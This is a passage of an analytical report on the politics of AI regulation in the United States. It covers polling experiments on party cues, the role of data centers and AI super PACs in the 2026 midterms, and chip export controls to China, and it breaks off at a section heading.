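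The main proposal would require new AI programs that help decide who gets a loan, a job, medical coverage or government benefits to pass tests for legal compliance, privacy, security and unintended bias. The government could block any that failed from general use. Other proposals dealt with weapons and deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). The table gives percentages, with a range where respondents rated several arguments.

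| Proposal | Convinced by arguments for (R / D) | Convinced by arguments against (R / D) | Favored it in the end (R / D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test high-impact programs before use | 77–86 / 79–86 | 65–73 / 54–69 | 84 / 81 |
| Audit high-impact programs already in use | No separate arguments | No separate arguments | 82 / 78 |
| Tell the government, on request, how a program was trained | 81–82 / 78–81 | 62–67 / 58–65 | 77 / 76 |
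| Label public deepfakes | 85–87 / 83–84 | 57–61 / 51–55 | 83 / 81 |
| Ban deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 83–84 / 82–84 | 57–61 / 48–52 | 83 / 78 |
| Seek a treaty against weapons that fire without a human decision | 78–81 / 75–83 | 65–68 / 58–62 | 75 / 77 |

Republicans accepted most of the objections and supported the proposals anyway. The most successful objection to testing was that federal officials would build their own biases, liberal or conservative, into the tests. It convinced 73% of Republicans, yet 84% of Republicans favored the tests, so at least 57% of Republicans found the objection convincing and still favored testing.

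The tests would look for bias by race and gender, among other problems, and bias has divided legislators in several states. The argument about bias was convincing to 77% of Republicans and 79% of Democrats, though it was the weakest of the five arguments for testing in both parties. Republican voters seem less hostile to the subject than Republican legislators are, but the proposal combined bias with privacy and hacking, so we can't tell how Republicans would respond to a bill about bias alone.

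The survey was a gentler test of the proposals than a real campaign would be. None of the five objections to testing mentioned China, although Trump's supporters rely heavily on arguments about it, and none of the arguments came with party labels. Because everyone read the same material, the survey can't show whether the arguments changed anyone's mind. The respondents also came from online panels, and people willing to spend 20 minutes on AI policy may be unusually open to it.

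The program had asked similar questions in February 2024, under Biden. Support for testing was 81% then and 79% in 2025. The share convinced by the first argument for testing fell three points in each party, from 86% of Republicans and 89% of Democrats (Voice of the People, 2024). Support for the weapons treaty fell further, from 81% to 74%, but mainly among Democrats. The Program for Public Consultation's *Nine Major Proposals for Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* reported 2024 support of 85% among Democrats and 77% among Republicans, which fell by eight and two points respectively by 2025. The first survey covered registered voters and the second all adults, so small changes are hard to interpret. Still, these results show no sign that Republicans turned against regulation once a president who opposed it took office.

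### Messages and candidates in Republican states

A survey by the conservative Institute for Family Studies came closer to imitating an election. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 people, in a national sample and in larger samples from Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah and Michigan. They first showed respondents unattributed quotations about AI from five public figures, in random order.

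Nationally, voters agreed most with Pope Leo XIV's call for AI developers to cultivate moral discernment, at 60%. Senator Hawley's claim that AI works against the working man drew 44% agreement, and a passage on scientific progress by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, drew 38%. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, called for removing red tape so that American companies can win, and 35% agreed while 21% disagreed. Voters agreed least with the investor Marc Andreessen, who called developing AI a moral obligation, with 32% agreeing and 31% disagreeing.

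Removing the names made sense for comparing messages, but it also removed the party cue. A Republican who disliked Sacks's words might have liked them better if they had been presented as the president's policy. The quotations also make claims of different strength, and it is easier to agree that engineers should be moral than that AI undermines America.

The second test was a randomized experiment. Toscano and Stone told each respondent about one candidate in their district, either a Democrat or a Republican, who held one of three positions:

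- AI companies should be legally liable for harms to children.
- Federal law should limit state regulation of AI.
- Power plants for AI data centers should get permits faster.

Respondents then said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Both Trump and Harris voters rewarded candidates who supported liability. Republicans nationally were fairly neutral on limits to state regulation, but Trump voters in the 17 states where he did best penalized Republican candidates who supported such limits. Trump voters in Democratic states favored those candidates. Permits for power plants made little difference to Republicans.

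The result for the 17 states calls for some caution because Toscano and Stone grouped the states this way after noticing that Republicans there differed from Republicans elsewhere. A pattern that researchers find by dividing the data after a first look is more likely to be a fluke than one they set out to test. They also warn readers to be skeptical of people's reports about changing their vote. A voter who says she is less likely to support a Republican over AI may still vote for him in November because of taxes.

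The Institute for Family Studies has repeatedly warned against preemption, and its *On AI, Trump Should Support Red States* (2026) calls the president's authority to block state laws "dubious at best". The institute's summary of the experiment, *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, says these voters will oppose Republican candidates who push policies to speed up AI. But the brief itself found at most very modest effects for data centers, so its evidence for that claim is mainly about preemption.

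In the same survey, about 69% of voters supported major fines if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant, and 70% if it gave instructions to a terrorist. Support in the Republican states tended to be slightly above the national average. Liability after a disaster is a milder policy than testing before release, but the frontier bills are meant to prevent these kinds of harm.

### How far voters follow their party

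The best-known demonstration that party can override policy is Cohen's *Party Over Policy* (2003). Cohen recruited 79 students with strong political views, 48 liberal and 31 conservative, and gave them an invented newspaper report about a state welfare plan. One version of the plan offered a family with one child almost $800 a month, plus food stamps, housing help and college tuition. The other offered $250 and almost none of the extras.

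Cohen also varied who supported the plan. Half the students read that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans were in favor, and the other half read the reverse. Each version quoted a politician from each side. The students then rated the plan from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favor).

| Students | Average rating if their party supported the plan | Average rating if their party opposed it | Difference |
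|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 5.46 | 3.15 | 2.31 |
| Conservatives | 5.49 | 2.69 | 2.80 |

These are large differences on a seven-point scale. The plan's generosity had no significant effect on support for it among either liberals or conservatives. Liberals supported a harsh plan if Democrats did, and conservatives supported a lavish one if Republicans did. Most participants remembered the plan's details accurately, so inattention doesn't explain the result. They also denied that their party had influenced them much, rating its influence at 3.25 on another seven-point scale and that of the plan's details at 5.71.

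Cohen's sample was small, and he chose students with unusually strong political commitments, so the effect is probably smaller among ordinary voters. His party cue was also stronger than any that voters have received on AI, because House Republicans are far from 95% united on compulsory testing.

One unexpected finding was that liberal and conservative students both liked a welfare plan better when it came from the party they thought less likely to propose it. When Republicans backed the plan, generous welfare scored 4.94 and stringent welfare scored 3.70. If AI regulation works the same way, a Republican sponsor may increase public support for a safety bill as well as adding a vote.

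Barber and Pope (2019) tested whether people follow cues from Trump himself. He had made both liberal and conservative statements on several issues, so they could truthfully attribute either position to him. This helped them separate loyalty from ideology, because a conservative who adopts a liberal position after hearing that Trump holds it is evidently following Trump. Many conservatives did this. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, self-described conservatives and people who knew little about politics were the most likely to accept his position, whether it was liberal or conservative.

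This suggests that Trump could move many Republicans either against a safety law or towards one. The September accord said it might make sense to turn its steps into law. If he sent Congress such a bill, a good part of his base would probably support it, including some people who now agree with him that the danger is a hoax.

Real reforms can have this effect too. In *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, Němčok, Wass and Vesa studied two reforms in Finland and found that voters' preferences shifted in response to welfare measures from the parties they supported. The researchers could not assign the reforms at random, but the voters reacted to real policies rather than an invented newspaper report.

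### When information weakens the cue

Later experiments found that voters follow their party less when they know what a policy does. *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (Bullock 2011) reports two experiments in which information about a policy affected people's attitudes at least as much as cues from party leaders did. Bullock adds that people rarely have even a modest amount of such information. In *Informing the Electorate?*, Boudreau and MacKenzie (2014) gave people party endorsements, policy information, both or neither before asking about real ballot initiatives. Those who received both didn't simply follow their party.

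An experiment on taxes, which its researchers summarized on a London School of Economics blog site (LSE, 2019), helps explain why. Democrats would accept their party's position for or against a sales tax as an alternative to income tax, but they became less willing once they learned that a sales tax falls more heavily on the poor. Parties had less influence when a policy's ideological meaning was obvious from the start.

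*Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* reports two large experiments by Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, University of London. Policy information reduced the influence of party cues, but effortful thinking on its own did not. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) reports that the work has since appeared in *Political Psychology*.

These findings seem to conflict with the history of climate opinion, where voters divided by party as they learned more. The difference probably lies in what they learned. Voters have a reason to judge a rule for themselves if they learn what it would do, but a reason to pick a side if they learn only where the parties stand. News coverage of a fight in Congress tends to give them more information about the parties' positions than about the rule's effects.

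If this is right, party cues should have less effect on questions such as whether companies must test a dangerous system before release, because most people can see the purpose of testing. Cues should have more effect on whether CAISI needs a basis in law or whether a federal rule should be a floor or a ceiling, because few voters know what these choices involve and they have little except their party to guide them. Trust in experts could be another weak point. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) described AI as not polarized, much as in 2022, but found that trust in scientists to keep the public's interests in mind differed by party. A safety campaign that relies on the authority of scientists may therefore persuade fewer people in one party than in the other.

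### Experiments on AI itself

Toscano and Stone's candidate experiment comes close to testing party cues on AI, because it assigned a candidate's party at random. But it measured how a policy changes people's view of a candidate, whereas a test of party cues would measure how a candidate's or leader's support changes people's view of the policy. Researchers could, for example, tell one random group of Republicans that Trump opposes compulsory testing, another that he supports voluntary testing, and a third nothing, and then ask all three about the same bill. The second group matters because Trump's actual position includes some support for voluntary testing as well as some opposition to compulsory testing.

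In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, a trial registered in August 2026, Wang (2026) planned to recruit 600 to 800 people online and randomly assign them to three groups. Participants in the first group reflect on their economic identity, those in the second reflect on their cultural identity, and those in the third do neither. All participants then divide $100 among four organizations that address different consequences of AI, and say how much they support policies on inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination.

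The trial contains no party cue, but it could test whether opinions on AI change when people think of themselves as part of a cultural group instead of an economic one. If they do, campaigns could divide voters over AI without any new facts about the technology. The registry entry, last updated on 6 September, contains no results. With 800 participants, the trial has a good chance of detecting a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation between any two of the three groups. It could detect whether the reflection affects one kind of participant more than another only if the effects differ by about half a standard deviation. That is a lot to expect from a few minutes of reflection, so a null result would not rule out smaller differences.

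### Trump's opposition as an uncontrolled test

Trump's attacks on AI regulation gave Republican voters a real party cue, though it was not randomly assigned. Opposition to preemption had already held steady after an earlier cue. In June 2025, *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (Toscano and Bailey, 2025) found three-to-one opposition to blocking state AI laws for ten years. The same institute asked about preemption again in November, when the White House was backing it and a draft of Trump's order had leaked. *Poll: Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3-to-1* reported the same margin. The two results are only roughly comparable because the second question mentioned a military spending bill and not a ten-year limit.

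Trump signed the order in December. Republican support for regulation didn't collapse in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of February and March 2026, or in the Navigator and Georgia polls after his September posts.

It is harder to say whether Republican support for more regulation fell at all, because that requires comparing the October figure with an earlier Republican answer to the same question. Navigator's total for more regulation rose six points between December 2025 and October 2026, which makes a large Republican fall unlikely. If Republicans were two-fifths of both samples and their support dropped by five points, support among everyone else would have had to rise by about 13 points to produce the overall increase. That is possible after a summer of AI incidents, but it would be a big change in ten months.

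Even steady Republican support wouldn't prove that cues have no effect, because the news might have raised support to 70% if Trump had kept quiet. A randomized experiment avoids this problem by comparing people who see the same news and differ only in whether they hear the cue. There is no such comparison group here, because everyone had the same president and lived through the same events that summer.

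The cue was also unclear, because Trump dismissed the danger in mid-September and signed a safety accord two weeks later, before the Georgia poll began. A loyal Republican could have taken either as his position. Other Republicans, such as DeSantis and Hawley, were signaling that they wanted stricter rules, and the White House's opposition to Utah's safety bill annoyed some of Trump's supporters. According to *Poll*, these supporters blamed Sacks for the president's friendliness to technology companies. Blaming Sacks let them reject the policy without feeling disloyal to Trump.

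Opinion may also need more time to move. Republicans have not yet seen Trump campaign for months against a particular safety bill, with most Republican leaders backing him and Democrats supporting the bill. Such a campaign would be much closer to the conditions in Cohen's experiment. It could happen in 2027, if a Democratic House passes a bill and Trump threatens to veto it.

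## The 2026 midterm elections

Voters in the midterms could judge candidates who had taken sides on AI, although no particular safety bill was at stake. Most of the argument was about data centers, the large buildings that house the computers used to train and run AI models. Democrats won by wide margins, and environmental groups and the libertarian magazine Reason both attributed part of the victory to data centers. The elections are therefore good evidence of how people feel about data centers, but much weaker evidence of whether the parties agree on AI safety.

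### What the exit poll measured

In NBC News's exit poll, 23% of voters said data centers were "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) also reports that 76% would oppose a new data center in their community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) adds that most opponents voted for Democrats. Most self-identified Republicans also opposed a local data center, but they still mainly voted for Republicans.

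NBC and CBS used the same survey, so their figures don't confirm each other. The research firm SSRS conducts it for seven news organizations. According to Associated Press' *What to know about The AP Voter Poll*, SSRS planned to interview about 75,000 voters nationwide, online and by phone, from 22 October to Election Day. It added about 25,000 interviews at polling places in 15 states. With a sample this large, how respondents were recruited is a bigger concern than random sampling error. Verasight (2026), a firm that recruits some of its panel through internet advertising, supplied 52,414 interviews, or about half of the planned total. SSRS adjusts for differences between these people and other voters. Any remaining error is unlikely to be so large that the true share is below half rather than 76%, but it could matter for closer results.

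A bigger problem is that news outlets differ on the wording of the question about what influenced people's votes. Nazzaro and Frazin describe it as asking about data centers, Reason as asking about AI data centers, and Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* as asking about AI and data centers. Someone afraid of losing her job to software might call "AI and data centers" crucial to her vote, but not data centers alone.

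The 56% who called the issue crucial or major could rate other issues just as highly. Reason reported that in an October NBC poll, only 3% chose AI data centers as the most important issue facing the country. The economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy all ranked higher in the exit poll.

The votes of data center opponents are also easy to overinterpret. Opponents made up 76% of the electorate, and a group that large was almost certain to favor Democrats in an election Democrats won comfortably. If Democrats had won 54% of the vote, for example, opponents could have split evenly only if two-thirds of all other voters had voted Democratic. That is implausible, because Republicans are friendlier to data centers than Democrats are.

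A better test compares people who are otherwise alike. TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August poll of 1,000 adults. Opponents of data centers preferred the Democratic House candidate by 48% to 25%, and the link remained after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. So the issue may have won Democrats some votes. But the link could also exist because people who had already tired of Trump turned against data centers when he praised them.

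### Local votes on data centers

Voters also decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, 21 of them in Ohio. Most proposed a ban, a temporary halt or stricter zoning. Nazzaro and Frazin report that voters sided against data centers in all but one, while Reason counts two exceptions. The measures were on ballots in states as different as California, Kansas and North Dakota, so many Republicans must have voted against data centers.

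These results don't show how the whole country would vote, because a measure is most likely to reach the ballot where residents have already organized against a project. But they fit the August survey, in which 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans opposed a data center in their community. The public was more evenly divided a year earlier. Fortune (2025) cited a September 2025 poll in which 44% of Americans said they would welcome a data center nearby.

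Trump said that people who want to live in "squalor" should not have a data center, and a September headline in Fortune's *U.S. midterm elections* quoted him calling opponents "backwards and poor". Most Republican voters opposed data centers anyway, which counts against the idea that voters simply follow their party. But people can judge a data center for themselves more easily than a frontier model, so Trump's opinion could carry more weight on AI safety.

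### Texas, Ohio and Georgia

Democrats ended long Republican control of the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, three states that have attracted many data centers. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that all three winners' platforms included hard-line positions on data centers.

In 2025, the Republican governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, said his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026, as opposition grew, he announced that the state would stop issuing permits for new data centers. Public Citizen then found that it was still issuing some, and officials had to shut down an automatic system. Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called it a pause "in name only", promised a moratorium on construction, and won the election. Ken Paxton, the state's Republican attorney general, also changed his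 position and lost the Senate race to James Talarico by 55.1% to 43%. Musk put an estimated $212 million behind Paxton, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk spent $474 million to keep Congress Republican* (2026).

Abbott and Paxton may have changed their positions too late for voters to believe them, or the change may have made no difference. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican campaign manager who now heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that Abbott might have done better if he had acted earlier and more firmly, but found it hard to say that Abbott would have won, given the size of his defeat.

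Ohio's Senate race was closer. Democrat Sherrod Brown beat Republican incumbent Jon Husted by about 49.7% to 45.5%, according to CryptoPotato's *Crypto PACs Lose Key Races After Spending Millions in Midterms* (2026). Democrats attacked Husted for supporting tax breaks for data center developers. Earlier in the year, the Republicans' own Senate campaign committee had warned that the issue was an "anchor" around his neck. That warning is better evidence than the winners' claims, because the committee had no reason to exaggerate the problem.

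Republican voters in Georgia were less hostile to data centers, with 47% opposed to building more in the October newspaper poll. Polls there are an uncertain guide to the outcome, though. Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026) found that pre-election polls understated the Democratic margin in the governor's race by 8.2 points. The error in the Texas governor's race was 8.9 points, and the average error across 27 statewide races was about 4 points.

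Democrats who emphasized data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, according to Reason. Its writer suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centers, so the issue did little to set Democrats apart. Candidates in harder races may also have been more likely to advertise on the issue. Adam Kovacevich, who heads Chamber of Progress, a center-left technology policy group, told Nazzaro and Frazin that the vote was "a referendum on Trump and his economy". That is probably the main explanation for the size of the Democratic victory, since Democrats won in many places where data centers weren't a major issue.

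### What the AI companies' money bought

AI companies and their executives paid for much of the campaign advertising about AI through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Super PACs focused on AI spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

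The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among its biggest donors. Its main rival, Public First (unrelated to the polling firm of that name), wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that none of the money went to elections.

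Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, so the companies' disagreement over regulation doesn't follow party lines. The table lists some of the networks' main election spending, as reported in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) and *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), and by Stan.

| Network | Candidate and race | Spending | Result |
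|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Against Alex Bores (D), New York House primary | $8.1 million | Bores lost |
| Leading the Future and a linked group | For Darline Graham (R), South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million | Graham lost |
| Leading the Future | For Aaron Flint (R), Montana House | $590,000 | Flint lost |
| Leading the Future | For Laurie Buckhout (R), North Carolina House | $509,000 in her primary | Buckhout lost in November |
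| Leading the Future | For Jared Moskowitz (D), Florida House | Over $300,000 in his primary | Moskowitz won |
| Public First | For Alex Bores (D), New York House primary | About $15 million | Bores lost |
| Public First | For Valerie Foushee (D), North Carolina House | Over $1.6 million in her primary | Foushee won |
| Public First | For Rhett Marques (R), Alabama House | $960,000 in his primary | Marques lost in November |
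| Public First | Against Gabe Evans (R), Colorado House | $600,000 | Evans lost |
| Public First | For Pete Ricketts (R), Nebraska Senate | $263,000 in his primary | Ricketts won |

The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, according to Sledge. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* puts Leading the Future's share at $27.4 million, which leaves about $23 million for Public First. Public First also gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53. Wiener was ahead in his race when UA.News reported the contribution.

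Both networks spent far less on the general election. Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats, and had just over $20 million left at the end. These totals may be incomplete. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), citing Sledge's investigation, says the network sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, a practice that one watchdog considers a breach of disclosure rules.

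Most Republicans backed by either network lost, as would be expected in a Democratic landslide regardless of what voters thought about AI. The networks' wins are also weak evidence of voters' views on AI. Dozens of candidates supported by Leading the Future won, but most would have won without help. White says these groups spend small sums on near-certain winners partly to improve their record.

White's figures on competitive races should also be read with care, because they combine AI and cryptocurrency money. In races called by the morning after the election, she counted $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. About $64 million of the losing money came from crypto groups trying to defeat Brown in Ohio. Without that race, the losing total would be smaller than the winning total.

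South Carolina offers better evidence on the effect of AI money, because the industry spent more on Graham than on any other candidate in a competitive general election. She lost to Democrat Annie Andrews in a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Andrews called Graham "Data Center Darline", making the industry's support part of the case against her. One race can't show how many votes Graham lost because of that support, but other Republicans could reasonably conclude that it is risky.

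AI companies seem to have noticed the risk. Sledge found that only 5% of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. In September, Brockman backed out of giving Leading the Future another $25 million, and in October OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Still, Leading the Future plans to spend again in 2028.

### Data centers, jobs and loss of control

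People may vote against a data center because they worry that it will harm the neighborhood, that AI will take jobs, or that humans will lose control of AI. Only the last worry is about AI safety in the narrow sense, and it played the smallest part in the campaign.

The August survey asked people to explain their opposition in their own words. In their answers, 28% mentioned environmental harm, 15% mentioned noise and other effects on quality of life, and 10% mentioned utility bills. Another 13% said they distrusted AI or the industry, including one person who wanted AI "proven safe" before companies deployed it on a massive scale. If everyone who worried about losing control of AI is in that last group, they made up at most about one in eight of those who answered.

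None of the four groups of answers was specifically about jobs, but Steinhauser told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centers stand for voters' fear "about being replaced by AI". He may be right about some voters, because people who fear for their jobs can vote against a data center but not against a language model. But he leads a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, so he has a reason to see a broader protest in the results.

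Worries about data centers, job losses and dangerous AI models call for different laws. A county can protect its water supply by refusing a data center permit, but the developer can train the same model elsewhere, with the same dangers. Job retraining and unemployment benefits would help people who lose their jobs but would not make any model safer. Tests, audits and incident reports address loss of control and misuse but would not reduce the noise from a data center's cooling system. A candidate can therefore win votes by opposing data centers without taking a position on frontier models.

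The clearest contest over frontier safety was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City, where Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost to Micah Lasher. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores's defeat wasn't a vote against the cause. It also doesn't prove that industry money can defeat its critics, since Public First spent almost twice as much for Bores as Leading the Future spent against him. Republicans took no part in the primary, so it isn't evidence of whether the parties agree.

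Colorado's 8th House district is a slightly better test. Manny Rutinel, a Democrat who had promoted AI regulation in the state legislature, made that record central to his campaign and beat Evans, the Republican incumbent. But Rutinel supported several kinds of state AI laws, and he ran in an exceptionally good year for Democrats. Without knowing how many of his voters cared about AI, we can't separate the effect of his position on AI from the effect of his party's advantage.

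### Which party voters trust on AI

A party can benefit from an issue in one election without earning voters' lasting trust on it. In polls, voters trust Democrats more than Republicans on AI, but the size of the lead is uncertain.

Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, a survey of 1,074 likely voters in mid-September, reports a "significant advantage" for Democrats on AI, but its public summary doesn't give the size of that advantage. In the survey, 64% of voters wanted the government to regulate AI, up from 61% in March. Rasmussen pays for its own polls and earns money from subscriptions, sponsorships and advertising.

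Democrats led Republicans on trust by only two points in AP-NORC's September poll, in which 39% trusted neither party. They led by five points in the April poll that Fox News paid for, which didn't offer "neither" as an answer.

None of these sponsors is a party or an AI campaign group, so deliberate slanting is less likely. A two-point lead is too small to distinguish from a tie. If the autumn polls underestimated Democrats on AI as they did in the statewide races, the true lead would be larger, but an error in predicting votes doesn't necessarily carry over to a question about trust. The safest reading is that Democrats have a modest advantage among voters who trust either party, and that either party could still win the trust of a large group of other voters.

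### Will the parties move apart or together?

If Democrats believe AI won them votes, they have a reason to emphasize their differences with Republicans. Some are already doing so. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said the new majority must protect Americans from "AI billionaires", and Senator Ed Markey promised technology executives a flood of subpoenas. Miller and colleagues report that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in the election cycle and the Brockmans gave $50 million, both mostly to Republicans. Republicans would find it easier to vote for an independent audit than to join a campaign against their party's donors.

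But Republican losses could also push the party towards regulation. Abbott and Paxton moved that way before voting began, and many other Republican candidates distanced themselves from unrestricted data center construction. The party's remaining legislators have seen a colleague take the industry's money and lose in a state that Trump won easily. Most of the party's supporters oppose data centers, so it could change position without abandoning them.

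This pressure may not be strong, for two reasons. First, many of the Republicans who lost held competitive seats and had the most to gain from changing position. Those who remain mostly hold safer seats and may worry more about a primary challenger than a Democrat. Second, Trump gave no sign of changing his mind. Days after the election, he threatened to penalize American companies that build data centers abroad. The Senate, still under Republican control, then passed the bill to speed up approvals on federal land.

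So far, Republicans have moved further on data centers than on frontier models, and the two can come apart. A Republican governor might limit construction to keep bills down and still object to federal tests. What legislators do about frontier models in 2027 will therefore be more informative than what they do about permits:

- If the election is driving the parties apart, Democrats' lead on AP-NORC's trust question should grow well beyond its margin of error. Republican support for more regulation should fall below the 61% measured in October, and Republican cosponsors should start leaving safety bills.
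- If losses are pushing Republicans towards regulation, more than the twelve House Republicans who have already supported a safety measure should sign on. New support from members in safe seats would be especially informative. So would a vote for Fiefia's bill by Utah's Republican legislature.

Both could happen at once if Republican voters turn against regulation in general while some of their legislators accept audits. Pollsters could check this by asking separately about data centers, jobs and dangerous models.

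## Three disputes followed as cases: chips for China, slowing development, military use

Most voters give up little by opposing a data center. Politicians faced harder choices in three Washington disputes in 2026, because safety meant giving up something important in each. Limits on chip sales to China cost American companies revenue, a slowdown in AI development might end the country's lead, and limits on military use would restrict the armed forces.

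### Chip controls under Trump and Biden

Companies train advanced AI models on thousands of specialized chips, and the leading designer is Nvidia, an American company. Exporters need a license from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to sell the best of these chips to China.

The first Trump administration mostly targeted particular Chinese companies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the administration added some of them to a list of foreign buyers that sellers need a license to supply, and in 2020 it extended the rules to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology. Biden kept these restrictions and added limits on the technology itself. From 2022, selling certain advanced chips to any Chinese company required a license.

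After BIS restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100, the company slowed the connection between chips and sold these weaker versions in China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. In 2023, BIS closed this gap by also counting a chip's total processing performance and its performance density, and Nvidia brought out the H20 for China. In January 2025, days before Biden left office, BIS issued a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from getting computing power through other countries.

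Biden therefore built on Trump's policy instead of repealing it, which is more continuity than either president showed on rules for AI developers. Trump's second term is harder to classify. His administration rescinded Biden's last rule but added 65 Chinese companies and organizations to the restricted list by September 2025. It required a license for the H20, then in August 2025 approved sales on the condition that the government receive 15% of the proceeds. Some former officials accused the administration of trading national security for revenue. The condition also raises a legal problem, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a statute bars BIS from charging fees for export licenses.

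### The H200 decision and the committee vote

In December 2025, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, this time with 25% going to the government. A BIS rule followed in January. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) reported that its conditions included requiring the Chinese buyer to screen customers and having the chip's performance and security independently tested in the United States. The administration has made outside testing compulsory for a chip sold to China while leaving testing of American AI models voluntary.

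It defended the sales by saying the chips were generations behind the latest technology, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). Other supporters of looser controls argue that sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers, while strict controls push China to build its own industry. Critics reply that China is already trying to become self-sufficient and that American chips fill the gap until it succeeds. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told a hearing that unrestricted sales of Nvidia's chips would probably let China overtake the United States in AI.

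Mast had written a bill, the AI Overwatch Act, that would treat chip exports somewhat like arms sales. It set two performance thresholds. Chips above the first would need a license, which Congress could block by joint resolution. It would be illegal to export chips above the second to China and other countries of concern. The Star's *US lawmakers seek oversight of AI chip sales after Nvidia’s China win* (2026) noted that the ban would cover Nvidia's Blackwell chips, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least two years.

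David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, opposed the bill and endorsed a post on X that said it would handicap Trump and that "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staff were behind it. The committee still approved the bill 42 to 2 on 21 January 2026. According to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026), the only members who withheld support were three Republicans: Andy Barr and Rich McCormick, who voted no, and Darrell Issa, who voted present because he thought Congress would make a poor regulator.

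This vote is some of the best evidence of a bipartisan consensus on any AI policy. The White House had clearly signaled that it opposed the bill, but nearly all Republicans on the committee voted for it. Mast made that easier by presenting the bill as support for Trump's existing limits on the most advanced chips. He also said he had based part of the text on technical help from the administration.

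Republicans on the committee would vote to give Congress a check on future licenses, but not to declare that the president had made a dangerous decision. Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, proposed adding a statement that selling H200s to China endangers national security. The committee rejected it along party lines, even though Mast had said he advised Trump against the sales. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted an outright ban on H200 sales and accepted the weaker bill as a way to delay them.

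### The licensing records

Congress could not easily judge the sales because export licenses are normally confidential. The Export Control Reform Act lets the chair or senior minority member of the responsible committees demand the information. Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren, both Democrats, used that power to ask about the H200 licenses, according to the Office of Rep. Meeks. Mast went further on 19 November by publishing licensing records. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) described the release as the most detailed disclosure in the law's history.

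Companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved 879,868, about a quarter. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* lists 150,000 approved chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD. All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubted that Commerce had seriously reviewed the risks.

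Two details make the records less damning. The Pentagon added some of the buyers to its list only after BIS had approved their licenses, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), which cites Bloomberg Law. None of the approved chips had shipped as of May, according to Lau and colleagues, who add that Nvidia has since halted its H200 shipments. The records are therefore better evidence of what the administration was willing to allow than of what China received.

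By then the administration was tightening its policy too. On 16 November, Commerce issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from renting restricted chips in data centers abroad. The Biden rule that Trump rescinded had also tried to close this gap. The new rule requires a license when a Chinese company has advanced chips made by foreign manufacturers such as Samsung. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, praised it. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had recently canceled a $150 million contract to lease Blackwell chips.

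### Three bills in the defense bill

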